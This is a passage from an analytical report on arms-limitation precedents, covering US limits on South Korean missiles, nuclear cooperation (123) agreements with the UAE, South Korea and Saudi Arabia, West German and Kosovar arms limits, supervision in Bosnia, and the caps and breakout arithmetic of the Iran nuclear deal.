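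The 180 km ceiling lasted about 22 years, the 300 km ceiling nearly 12, and the combined limit of 800 km and 500 kg only five. Each concession may have made the next easier to request, but North Korea was becoming more dangerous over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the precedents mattered.

### How the United States could tell

Neither government is publicly known to have set up an inspection system for the guidelines. The United States could learn a good deal without one, because engineers have to fly a missile before anyone can rely on it, and radar can track the flight. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile's maximum range depends on its speed when the engine stops:

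range ≈ speed² ÷ 9.81

A missile needs a speed of about 1,330 metres per second to travel 180 km, and about 2,800 metres per second to travel 800 km. Firing it steeply so that it lands close by doesn't hide how far it can fly, because an observer can still measure its speed. Payload is harder to observe because radar can't measure a warhead's weight, but the Americans had helped to build the early missiles and could estimate how much those designs would carry.

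South Korea could also work around the limits without breaking them. The 300 km limit of 2001 did not apply to cruise missiles, which fly low under continuous power, and South Korea developed one with a much longer range. After 2017 it developed the Hyunmoo-4, which carries two tonnes for 800 km, according to Mönch's *Farther, More Precisely*. South Korea took advantage of the looser payload rules while keeping the missile's range exactly at the remaining limit, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below American chip thresholds.

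### What a 123 agreement contains

American companies may export reactors, reactor fuel and related technology to a country only if it has a cooperation agreement with the United States under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. These *123 agreements* are similar to treaties and have standard terms. The National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation* explains that Congress reviews each agreement for 90 days. Congress can stop an agreement only with a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto.

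The sensitive activities are enrichment and reprocessing. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to between 3% and 5% for most reactors and about 90% for a weapon. *Reprocessing* extracts plutonium from spent fuel. The Act gives the United States several kinds of control:

- **Inspection.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, must be able to inspect the supplied material. This duty lasts for as long as the material stays in the country, even if the agreement itself ends.
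- **Consent.** The partner needs American permission before it enriches or reprocesses material covered by the agreement.
- **Peaceful use.** The partner may not use what it receives for any military purpose, including one that involves no explosive.
- **Return.** If the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement, the United States can demand its material and equipment back, along with any plutonium or other weapons-usable material produced with them.

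The consent right covers American goods and the nuclear material produced with them. If South Korea burns American fuel in a reactor, the right also covers the plutonium in the spent fuel. It may not cover uranium from another supplier used in a plant built without American equipment. Few countries can use that gap, and South Korea can't do so easily because it built its nuclear industry on American reactor designs.

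The right of return is harder to use than the right to refuse consent, because nobody can ship back a working power station and a government that has just tested a bomb is unlikely to hand over its plutonium. Refusing a demand for return would at least put the other side in breach and give the United States a legal reason to stop further supply.

### The Emirati renunciation and South Korea's consent rule

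The UAE's 2009 agreement goes beyond the standard terms. It prohibits enrichment and reprocessing, whoever supplied the uranium, and requires the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. American officials call this combination the "gold standard". Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet that standard.

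In return, the UAE could build the Barakah nuclear power plant with South Korean help, PBS reported. It gave up enriching uranium, which it had little commercial reason to do. Menton notes that most states have found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make their own. The UAE also obtained a clause that allows its agreement to be revised if a neighbour gets more permissive terms from the United States.

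South Korea had more to lose than the UAE when it renewed its agreement with the United States in 2015. It already ran a large fleet of reactors, exported them, and had nowhere to store its spent fuel permanently. It did not renounce enrichment or reprocessing, but it needs American consent to do either with material covered by the agreement. The agreement lasts 20 years, compared with 30 for the UAE's, and it created a joint commission in which South Korea can ask for more freedom.

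The Emirati promise is easier to check than South Korea's. If inspectors found a working enrichment plant in the UAE, it would be a breach wherever the uranium came from. If they found an unauthorised plant in South Korea, they would also have to ask whose fuel and equipment it contained.

### South Korea's attempt to loosen the rule

In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States backed a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, within the existing 123 agreement. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. Under the trade terms in the same document, South Korea would invest $350 billion in the United States and pay lower tariffs.

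The legal position has not changed since. Delegations met in June 2026 and planned a second round for July, but by 1 October they had not set a date, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). The foreign ministry hoped the talks would speed up after Trump announced details of $200 billion of the investment. A deputy foreign minister told South Korean lawmakers that investment was "closely linked to security matters". At the end of October, a senior presidential official said the security talks were still on hold, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026).

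Around the same time, an American official told reporters in Seoul that he saw opportunities to work together on enrichment and reprocessing, but that "there are a lot of issues" to settle first (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*). South Korea also needs a separate arrangement for its submarfuel, because a 123 agreement prohibits military use. In September it notified the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations on how to safeguard nuclear material in submarines.

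The United States needs South Korea as well. It wants to quadruple its nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050 but has built few reactors in recent decades. Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, reports that American officials regard Korean companies as almost essential to this expansion. South Korea has so far used this position to obtain a promise of talks about enrichment, while its investments have proceeded separately and faster.

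### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the option to enrich uranium and refused the terms that the UAE had accepted. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1988 and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). But its crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would pursue nuclear weapons if Iran acquired them.

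The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement in July 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it upholds the "highest standards" of nonproliferation (U.S. Department of Energy, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The administration had told Congress in November 2025 that the agreement would not meet the gold standard (Davenport, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, 2026).

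Under the public text, the two countries will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If they conclude it does, American companies would build and control a plant that enriches uranium to no more than 5%, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Ynet's *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*. A further study would consider enrichment to 20%. Uranium at that level has civilian uses, but reaching it completes much of the technical work needed for a weapon.

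Davenport cites a Journal report that if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to enrich alone or with another partner. If that is right, a negative finding would delay a Saudi programme without prohibiting it. The ten-year term may be in one of two secret letters that accompany the agreement, which the administration has refused to publish.

Trump has said there will be no enrichment. The text of the Saudi agreement leaves enrichment possible but does not oblige the United States to supply the technology, according to an American memo quoted in WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*. Any uranium the United States supplies must be low-enriched, apart from small samples, and either side can end the 30-year agreement with a year's notice, according to the letter to Congress reported in Babli's *טראמפ חושף*.

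| | UAE, 2009 | South Korea, 2015 | Saudi Arabia, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Prohibited | With American consent | Joint study, then possible approval |
| Additional Protocol | Required | In force | Not required |
| Term | 30 years | 20 years | 30 years |

Saudi Arabia accepted extra inspections under a bilateral agreement instead of adopting the Additional Protocol. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), these inspections would apply only to installations covered by the 123 agreement. A plant that Saudi Arabia built with Chinese or Russian help would not be subject to them, though ordinary IAEA safeguards would still apply. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has called the inspection terms satisfactory.

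As of early December, the US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted to stop it. The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns* reports that congressional aides expected a close Senate vote but doubted that opponents could overcome a veto. Since the signing, Trump has also insisted that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel before the deal becomes final, a condition that is not in the signed text.

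### What held the limits in place

The United States had the most leverage where it supplied something its partner would keep needing. By 2021 South Korea could design missiles without American help, and nobody could take back what its engineers had learned. It still relied on American military protection, which may be why it negotiated each change to the guidelines instead of ignoring them. Reactors need new fuel every year or two and spare parts for decades, so a nuclear supplier can still withhold them long after the original sale.

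Competition from China and Russia weakens American leverage less than people on both sides of the debate often suppose. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has argued that without a deal Saudi Arabia would build its programme with one of them. Both would probably sell it reactors, but Menton observes that neither has shown much interest in selling its customers more sensitive technology such as enrichment. If the United States insisted on limiting enrichment, it could lose the reactor contracts, but Saudi Arabia would not necessarily find an enrichment plant elsewhere.

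A threat from a neighbour can make a dependent state want the forbidden capability and make the supplier readier to allow it. The threat from North Korea made South Korea want longer-range missiles and led the United States to see them as useful. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium in 2009, before Iran attacked it. The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* argues that, since Iran has struck almost every country in the region in 2026, many of their leaders will probably conclude that they would benefit from a nuclear deterrent. Enrichment would bring the UAE closer to one, so it now gives up more by renouncing enrichment than it did in 2009.

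The UAE's agreement lets it ask for a revision if a neighbour gets better terms. This clause was supposed to protect the UAE from regretting its early agreement if a rival held out for more and got it. It also gave the United States a reason not to make concessions to Saudi Arabia, because it would have to expect a request from the UAE next. The United States made a deal with Saudi Arabia anyway, so the UAE now has grounds to ask for a revision, though Washington would still have to agree to new terms.

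South Korea has no such clause but makes the same comparison. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that the Saudi terms strengthened South Korea's case for more freedom. The argument is reasonable, because South Korea accepts the Additional Protocol and has operated reactors for decades, while Saudi Arabia has rejected the protocol and has no power reactor.

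### Whether they prevented anything

Supporters of these limits can point out that the UAE operates a nuclear power station but has no enrichment plant, and that South Korea has one of the world's largest nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, credits controls on nuclear material with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine. South Korea also formally accepted a 180 km limit on the range of its ballistic missiles for 22 years, although it had the engineers and the motive to build longer-range ones.

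These outcomes don't show how much the limits contributed. The UAE might never have built an enrichment plant anyway, given the cost. States that want one can refuse the gold standard, as Saudi Arabia did for more than a decade, so those that sign tend to be the ones less interested in enrichment. South Korea abandoned its weapons programme under broader American pressure, while it depended on American troops for its defence. The consent rule probably mattered more in South Korea than the renunciation did in the UAE, since successive South Korean governments have wanted to enrich or reprocess and have not done so.

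The missile guidelines look more like a delay. South Korea has since built the Hyunmoo-5, which can carry a warhead of about eight tonnes. The delay also did harm outside the military. Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?* complains that the guidelines held back South Korea's space programme while North Korea, which had accepted no such limits, tested an intercontinental missile. A limit on a technology with both military and civilian uses restricts both, and people who wanted only the civilian use have good reason to resent it.

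Resentment gave South Korean presidents a popular reason to demand an end to the guidelines, though it did not make the country break them openly. But even a delay can be useful if the dependent state changes in the meantime. South Korea was a dictatorship with a recent bomb programme when it accepted the 180 km ceiling. When the last ceiling ended, it had been a democracy for more than thirty years, and the United States had much less reason to fear what it would do with its missiles.

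## Arms limits as a condition of sovereignty in West Germany and Kosovo

West Germany in 1954 and Kosovo in 2008 accepted arms limits in order to govern themselves, whereas South Korea and the UAE were already sovereign when they accepted limits in exchange for technology. In *conditional sovereignty*, a state gains or regains self-government on condition that it accepts limits or outside supervision. The stronger partners of West Germany and Kosovo could withhold recognition and military protection, and West Germany's could also refuse to end their military occupation.

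Writers on AI agreements draw mostly on nuclear arms control, and neither West Germany nor Kosovo appears to be an established precedent among them. Both are still useful comparisons because they combined written limits with outside inspectors or supervisors and a procedure for loosening the limits.

### What West Germany gave up in 1954

By 1954 the United States, Britain and France had occupied western Germany for nine years. They wanted West German soldiers to help defend Europe against the Soviet Union, but many in France feared a new German army. In August the French parliament rejected a plan to put German units into a joint European force. In Paris on 23 October, the governments agreed instead that the occupation would end and West Germany would join NATO and the Western European Union, a defence pact with Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

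The Western European Union's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954) revised a 1948 treaty that had been partly aimed at Germany. It replaced a phrase about a renewed German "policy of aggression" with one about promoting European unity. West Germany also received a promise of military help if it was attacked, and Britain agreed to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the European mainland.

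The main limit began as a unilateral declaration that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, made in London on 3 October. The other governments recorded their agreement with it in a protocol. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), West Germany "undertook not to manufacture in its territory atomic, biological and chemical weapons".

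An annex defined these weapons. An atomic weapon was one that contained, or was designed to contain, nuclear fuel or radioactive isotopes and was capable of mass destruction, injury or poisoning. Nuclear fuel included uranium enriched to more than 2.1%, which is below the level that most power reactors use today. A reactor operator could still have such fuel, because the annex excluded anything used for civilian purposes or scientific research. The ban also excluded chemicals in quantities that did not exceed peaceful civilian needs. The definitions therefore depended on purpose as well as physical properties, and an inspector who found a toxic chemical would have had to judge how much of it the civilian economy needed.

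The wording left two larger gaps. West Germany had promised not to manufacture the weapons in its territory, but the promise did not cover possessing them or helping to make them elsewhere. In November 1954 a British member of parliament, Woodrow Wyatt, asked whether the agreements needed another protocol, since the articles on stocks did not specifically limit West German holdings of atomic weapons. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, replied that the control agency's existing powers were adequate, according to Hansard (1954), the record of the British parliament. The agency could indeed count stocks, but that power did not prohibit West Germany from having atomic weapons.

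Both gaps soon mattered. From the late 1950s, West German forces operated aircraft and launchers for American nuclear warheads, which stayed in American custody. In 1957 and 1958, France, West Germany and Italy held secret talks on developing nuclear weapons together, until Charles de Gaulle came to power in France and ended the project. West Germany accepted a general ban on acquiring nuclear weapons only when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

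Adenauer also promised not to make certain conventional weapons:

- long-range and guided missiles, and naval mines that explode in response to an outside influence such as a passing ship
- warships of more than 3,000 tons and submarines of more than 350 tons
- bombers for strategic purposes

West Germany could still build small anti-aircraft missiles. These could not exceed 2 metres in length, 30 centimetres in diameter, 660 metres per second in speed, 32 kilometres in ground range or 22.5 kilograms in warhead weight. An inspector could have checked the length, diameter and warhead weight with a tape measure and scales. The paragraph on strategic bombers consisted only of its title, with no comparable definition.

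### The Agency for the Control of Armaments

The allies set up the Agency for the Control of Armaments to check these promises. The Western European Union's council chose the agency's director unanimously for a single five-year term, which made him less dependent on any one government for his job. The agency examined budgets and statistics and could visit arms factories, depots and some military units. NATO inspected the forces under its own command.

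The agency had strong powers on paper. Governments had to tell it where their arms plants and depots were, including idle plants intended for arms production. Inspectors could demand free access and see the accounts, and were to visit at irregular intervals. An October 1954 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, called these visits "snap checks". Regulations reproduced in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1960), allowed national authorities to warn a factory that inspectors were coming unless the agency's director asked them not to.

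Inspections were to be directed to finished weapons and their components, "not to processes". This rule protected trade secrets, but it also kept the agency from inspecting research. A West German laboratory could have studied how to make a nerve agent without producing anything for the inspectors to count. The agency also could not operate outside the European mainland, so factories in Britain were exempt.

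If the agency found that West Germany was making a forbidden weapon, it had to report this to the council immediately. The council would ask for an explanation and, if it was not satisfied, decide what to do by a majority vote, which West Germany could take part in but not veto.

In practice the agency was weaker. It needed a further convention to protect private companies' legal rights during inspections, which the governments signed in 1957. The convention never came into force, so the agency inspected private factories only by arrangement with their owners. It also had trouble with France. The 1954 agreements covered stocks of conventional weapons in all the mainland states and let the council decide how many atomic weapons a member could keep on the mainland once it began producing them. The council never set a level for France, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960.

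Applying some controls to all the states involved made the arrangement less humiliating for West Germany. It also gave the inspecting states a reason to keep the inspectorate weak, because they had their own secrets to protect.

### How the conventional bans disappeared

The 1954 agreements had different procedures for changing different limits:

| Limit | How the members could change it |
|---|---|
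| West Germany's ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons | They could update the definitions, by unanimous vote; no procedure for cancelling the ban |
| West Germany's bans on missiles, mines, larger warships and bombers | NATO's commander recommends it, West Germany requests it, and two-thirds of the council agrees |
| List of weapons under stock control in all the mainland states | Unanimous vote |
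| Ceilings on members' forces under NATO command | Unanimous approval for an increase |

The second procedure required three parties to agree, so West Germany could not loosen the bans on its own, and its allies could not push it to build weapons it didn't want. A two-thirds majority of the seven members was five votes. If West Germany voted for its own request, it needed four of the other six, so France alone could not block the request.

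According to the Western European Union text, the council made the first change in May 1958, three years after the agreements took effect, when it amended the paragraph on missiles and mines. It amended that paragraph four more times by 1971. It amended the warship paragraph six times between 1958 and 1973 and cancelled it on 21 July 1980, after 25 years. On 27 June 1984 it cancelled the last of the conventional bans, on strategic bombers and what remained of the missile paragraph, after 29 years.

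To relax a limit, NATO's commander had to judge what the alliance's forces needed, which was easier than judging whether West Germany had become trustworthy. Tying the limits to military need also meant that they would weaken as West Germany became more useful against the Soviet Union, much as the limits on South Korea's missiles weakened as the threat from North Korea grew. The prohibition on atomic, biological and chemical weapons had no such procedure and outlasted all the other limits. The nature of the weapons may explain this as much as the drafting does, because West Germany's allies had far more reason to want it to have submarines than an atomic bomb.

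Members could leave the 1954 treaty after fifty years by giving a year's notice. UK Parliament's *Protocol No.III on the Control of Armaments* (1954) records that France gave notice on 30 June 2010 and that it took effect a year later. UK Parliament's *Protocol No.IV on the Agency of Western European Union for the Control of Armaments* (1954) gives the same dates for France's withdrawal from the agency's founding protocol, which Belgium and Greece also left. By then Germany had renewed its main promise elsewhere.

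### What Germany promised in 1990

Germany needed the consent of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France to reunite fully free of outside control, because the four powers still held rights over the country as a whole that dated from 1945. They and the two German states signed the Two Plus Four Treaty in Moscow on 12 September 1990. The four powers gave up their remaining rights, and in return the Germans accepted three military limits.

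Under Article 3, Germany renounces the manufacture and possession of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and control over them. Adding possession and control closed the gaps that Wyatt had worried about in 1954. In the same article, West Germany undertakes to reduce the united country's armed forces to 370,000 people within three to four years, with no more than 345,000 in the army and air force. Article 5 keeps foreign troops, nuclear weapons and their carriers out of the former East Germany.

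None of these limits has an end date, and the treaty has no withdrawal clause. It also created no inspectorate, but other bodies check compliance with parts of it, such as the IAEA for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for chemicals. Troop numbers are hard to conceal in a country whose parliament votes on the defence budget.

Germany has kept these promises, but keeping them has been easy so far. After the Cold War, its armed forces shrank to about half the ceiling of 370,000. The expansion it planned in late 2025, to as many as 270,000 active soldiers by 2035, would still leave them 100,000 below it. If Germany wanted to exceed the ceiling, Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's place in the treaty, would have a legal objection, while Germany's allies would probably welcome the extra soldiers.

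### Kosovo's supervised independence

Kosovo was a province of Serbia until 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia to stop its campaign against the province's ethnic Albanian majority. UN Security Council Resolution 1244 then placed Kosovo under international administration and left its final status open. In November 2005 the UN Secretary-General asked Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, to lead talks on that status.

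Ahtisaari concluded that Serbia and Kosovo would not agree, and in March 2007 he sent the Security Council a plan for supervised independence. An International Civilian Representative would have the final say on what the plan's civilian provisions meant. He could annul laws and decisions that violated it, and punish or remove officials who obstructed it. His mandate would have no fixed end date. The group of supporting states that appointed him would decide when Kosovo had done enough for the supervision to end.

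The plan provided for a new Kosovo Security Force. Muharremi (2016), in *Kosovo Security Force Is an Army*, sets out its limits, which were mostly easy to check:

- no more than 2,500 active members and 800 reservists
- light arms only, with no heavy weapons such as tanks, heavy artillery or "offensive air capability"
- at first, mainly crisis response, bomb disposal and civil protection

The International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works to prevent wars, had earlier proposed a similar force, a lightly equipped army of 2,000 to 3,000 people trained by a dedicated NATO mission. NATO did train the new force and kept thousands of troops in Kosovo. Because NATO was building the force, it could see whether the force had acquired tanks, so Kosovo needed nothing like the 1954 agency.

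The law on the force provided for a full review of the limits "not earlier than" five years after it took effect, but set no latest date for one. The limits would continue unless someone changed them.

### How Kosovo was bound without the Security Council

The Security Council never endorsed the plan. Eurasia Review's *The Ahtisaari Plan And North Kosovo* explains that by 2007 it was clear that disagreements between Western governments and Russia would prevent a new resolution. The plan's supporters therefore needed another way to bind the future state to it.

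When Kosovo's leaders declared independence on 17 February 2008, they accepted the plan's obligations in full and affirmed "clearly, specifically, and irrevocably" that Kosovo was legally bound by them. Muharremi treats this as a unilateral declaration with force in international law, the same kind of act as Adenauer's promise in 1954. Article 143 of Kosovo's constitution gave the plan precedence over every other law, including the constitution itself, so an ordinary act of parliament could not raise the troop ceiling while that article applied.

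Kosovo had strong reasons to do this. The United States and most European states were ready to recognise it on these terms, and NATO troops protected it from Serbia. Still, a new state can more easily abandon the promises it made to gain recognition once other states have recognised it. After that, the main things those states could still withhold from Kosovo were NATO's protection and future membership of NATO and the European Union.

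The supervising states ended their supervision on 10 September 2012, after about four and a half years. Kosovo's parliament removed the plan from the constitution that autumn. According to Muharremi, this left the limits on the security force in ordinary law, which a majority of the members present could change.

Kosovo's promise to be bound "irrevocably" remained. Muharremi argues that it lapsed through a radical change of circumstances, since the supervisors had found that Kosovo had met its obligations. This is the weakest part of his case. Circumstances have not changed in the legal sense just because a state has done what everyone hoped it would do. A better argument is that the states that received the promise released Kosovo from it. But they had found only that Kosovo had substantially implemented the plan, and that finding does not clearly cancel a limit meant to continue.

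The timing made this worse. The law on the security force dates from 2008, so the earliest possible review was in 2013. By then the International Civilian Representative had left and his office, which was best placed to settle what the plan still required, had closed.

### From security force to army

In March 2014 Kosovo's government proposed an army of 5,000, twice the size of the existing force. AFP (2014) reported that this would require a constitutional amendment. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members of parliament, including two-thirds of those in seats reserved for minorities, so Serb members, who opposed an army, could block it.

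Muharremi's legal brief, which the Kosovar Centre for Security Studies published two years later, offered a way around this. If the limits were only in ordinary law, parliament could build an army without amending the constitution or changing the force's name. It did so in December 2018, passing three laws to expand the force to 5,000 active members and 3,000 reservists and give it the task of defending the country. Serb members boycotted the vote.

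Serbia objected that Resolution 1244 allowed only the international force in Kosovo. The United States supported the change, but NATO's secretary general called it ill-timed. Zahir Tanin, the head of the UN mission in Kosovo, urged "utmost care" over the laws, according to the mission's news service. None of them could overrule the parliament. The old ban on offensive air capability would probably have covered the armed drones that Kosovo bought from Turkey in 2023.

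Kosovo's arms limits had lasted about ten years in law. Kosovo did not breach them while the supervisors were there, but afterwards it had to ask who was still entitled to enforce them. For more than fifty years, West Germany's allies had a standing council that could answer such questions. Kosovo's supervisors dissolved their office without clearly assigning that task to anyone else.

### Bosnia's open-ended supervision

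Foreign supervision of Bosnia and Herzegovina was set up without an end date. The peace agreement that ended the country's war in 1995 created the post of High Representative, a foreign official who oversees the civilian side of the settlement. Two years later the Peace Implementation Council, the states and organisations behind the agreement, backed his use of far-reaching powers to impose laws and dismiss officials. In 2008 the council adopted conditions for closing the office, known as the 5+2 agenda. One condition is an agreement on who owns the property of the former Yugoslav state, which Bosnian politicians have still not reached.

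Christian Schmidt, a German politician who had been High Representative for Bosnia since 2021, announced his resignation in May 2026. Meiborg (2026), in *Hoher Repräsentant für Bosnien*, reported in June that Europe and the United States disagreed over his successor and that Washington was threatening consequences. On 30 June the council's Steering Board, where the main states make the council's decisions, appointed Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, as temporary High Representative. He was to serve until 14 July at the latest, according to Mavrak (2026), in *Schmidt odlazi, Amerikanac od 1. srpnja privremeno na čelu OHR-a*.

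The Steering Board missed that deadline. The United States and Italy wanted an Italian diplomat, Antonio Zanardi Landi, while Germany and France proposed a French one, René Troccaz, and each side rejected the other's candidate (Mondo, *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu*). The board met again on 1 and 2 December without naming anyone. Crishock said afterwards that he would carry out the full mandate until the members reached a consensus (N1, *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*).

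The powers therefore survive by default. Jerković (2026), in *PIC traga za novim imenom, ko će u fotelju Christiana Schmidta?*, stresses that earlier High Representatives' decisions also remain in force. When supervisors need a consensus to change anything, a quarrel among them extends the supervision, even if the supervised country had little or nothing to do with it. With a fixed end date, the supervision would have ended unless the supervisors agreed to continue it.

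The office has also lost authority with some of the people it supervises. Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of the country, never recognised Schmidt, and neither did Russia or China, because the Security Council had not approved his appointment. Republika Srpska's prime minister, Savo Minić, argued in September that any agreement Bosnians reach themselves is better than an imposed decision, according to Mondo's *Minić*. A supervisor without the Security Council's approval depends much more on the consent of the people he supervises. Kosovo's supervisors also lacked that approval, but the government in Pristina had invited them.

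### Earned sovereignty and its critics

The best-known argument for such arrangements is Paul Williams and Francesca Jannotti Pecci's 2004 article *Earned Sovereignty*. It starts from a conflict in which a region demands independence and the central state refuses. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, compares the two sides to express trains on a single track, where one must reverse or both will crash. Outside the colonies, the central state nearly always won such conflicts, often after decades of war. Bangladesh was the exception.

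Williams and Jannotti Pecci propose settling a region's status in stages. The region first shares sovereign powers with the state or an international body and builds its own institutions, and a later procedure decides its final status. The parties can hand over powers in phases, make each phase conditional on meeting set standards, and keep some limits after independence. Williams and Jannotti Pecci call limits that continue after independence *constrained sovereignty*, and the ceiling on Kosovo's security force is an example. Kosovo's constitution also forbids the country to join another state, which was meant to reassure neighbours who feared a union with Albania.

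Temporary arms limits let other states recognize a new state without first deciding whether to trust it. The new state can accept the limits because it expects to outgrow them. Both benefits depend on a credible end to the limits. If the supervisors can add conditions whenever the new state meets the existing ones, it has less reason to meet them.

Critics answer that supervision can prevent the kind of government it is supposed to produce. In their 2003 article *Travails of the European Raj*, Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin compared Bosnia's High Representative to a colonial ruler. Bosnians could not vote him out, and the people he dismissed had no proper appeal. In 2004 Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, removed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in one day. When a foreign official will pass an unpopular but necessary law, local parties also don't have to bargain for it or defend it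 to voters, and they can blame him for the result.

Defenders of those powers can point to the common flag, currency design and number plates that the High Representative imposed in 1998, after the parties had failed to agree. The plates did not reveal which community a driver came from, which made it safer to travel around the country. That is a good argument for the early years, but it weakens over time, and politicians in 2026 have spent their whole careers working around the office. *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?* (Ferstl, 2026) names the Austrian diplomat Wolfgang Petritsch, a former High Representative, among those who now question the post itself.

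The objection applies much less to an arms limit than to a supervisor with general powers. West Germany could not build a large warship without its allies' consent, but after 1955 no foreign official could dismiss its ministers or write its tax laws, and its voters could hold the government responsible for almost everything it did. Kosovo had both kinds of restriction. Its politicians could campaign against the troop ceiling even while a foreign official could annul their laws.

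## Caps, inspection and expiry dates in the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran accepted numerical caps on its nuclear programme and closer inspection than any treaty required of it. In return it regained access to oil markets, international banking and foreign trade. Iran made the deal, called the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* or JCPOA (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Unlike the UAE, which had given up uranium enrichment altogether, Iran kept a small enrichment programme and a timetable for expanding it.

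Iran depended on the other parties to the deal for relief from sanctions, which had cut its oil sales and shut its banks out of international payments. The governments that lifted the sanctions could also bring them back. Iran didn't depend on them for technology, because it built its own centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

The JCPOA wasn't a treaty. Nobody signed it, and it describes Iran's steps as "voluntary measures". The UN Security Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which has the full text attached.

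### The caps and their dates

| Limit | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Research with uranium on four advanced centrifuge types only | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67%, and only at the Natanz plant | 15 years |
| No more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67% | 15 years |
| No reprocessing of spent fuel and no new heavy-water reactors | 15 years |
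| IAEA surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows | 20 years |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| No nuclear weapons | No end date |

Iran had to cut its stock of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). It also had to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. That left 6,104, and 1,044 of these were at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, where Iran could no longer enrich uranium. Iran stored the surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring and did not have to destroy them.

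Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. To block it, Iran agreed to rebuild its reactor at Arak to a design that would not produce weapons-grade plutonium, and to ship its spent fuel out of the country for the reactor's lifetime.

The limits were to loosen in stages. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could manufacture agreed numbers of two advanced centrifuge models, the IR-6 and IR-8, but without rotors. After eight and a half years, it could test up to 30 of each. Iran would therefore have better machines nearly ready when the ten-year cap on the old ones ended.

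### How the caps lengthened breakout time

All these numbers are proxy limits meant to lengthen Iran's *breakout time*. For Iran, this usually means the time it would need, after deciding to break the limits, to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, not counting the further work of building the weapon. The Obama administration estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it.

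A rough calculation shows where the year comes from. Engineers measure enrichment in *separative work units* (SWU). They give uranium with a share *x* of uranium-235 a value per kilogram:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The work is the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the feed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) takes 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium as enough for one weapon. Making that much at 90% from natural uranium takes about 5,456 kg of feed and leaves 5,431 kg of waste, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235:

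25 × 1.76 + 5,431 × 5.77 − 5,456 × 4.87 ≈ 4,800 SWU

An IR-1 does roughly 0.9 SWU of work a year, so the permitted machines would need

4,800 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.05 years

Iran could save time by starting with its stock of enriched uranium. Getting from 3.67% to 90% takes only about 1,300 separative work units (SWU), because the early stages of enrichment need most of the work. But that requires about 1,100 kg of uranium hexafluoride, nearly four times the permitted stock of 300 kg. With the full permitted stock, Iran would need about ten months, plus the time to rearrange its machines.

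Each cap therefore depended on the others. If Iran had cut its centrifuges to 5,060 but kept its old stockpile, it could have made the material for a bomb in about three and a half months. If it had held about 44 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enriching that uranium to weapons grade would have taken under 60 separative work units (SWU), which the same centrifuges could do in less than a week.

### How the inspectors checked

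The breakout calculation assumes that Iran uses plants and material the inspectors know about. Much of the verification system was meant to make a secret programme difficult.

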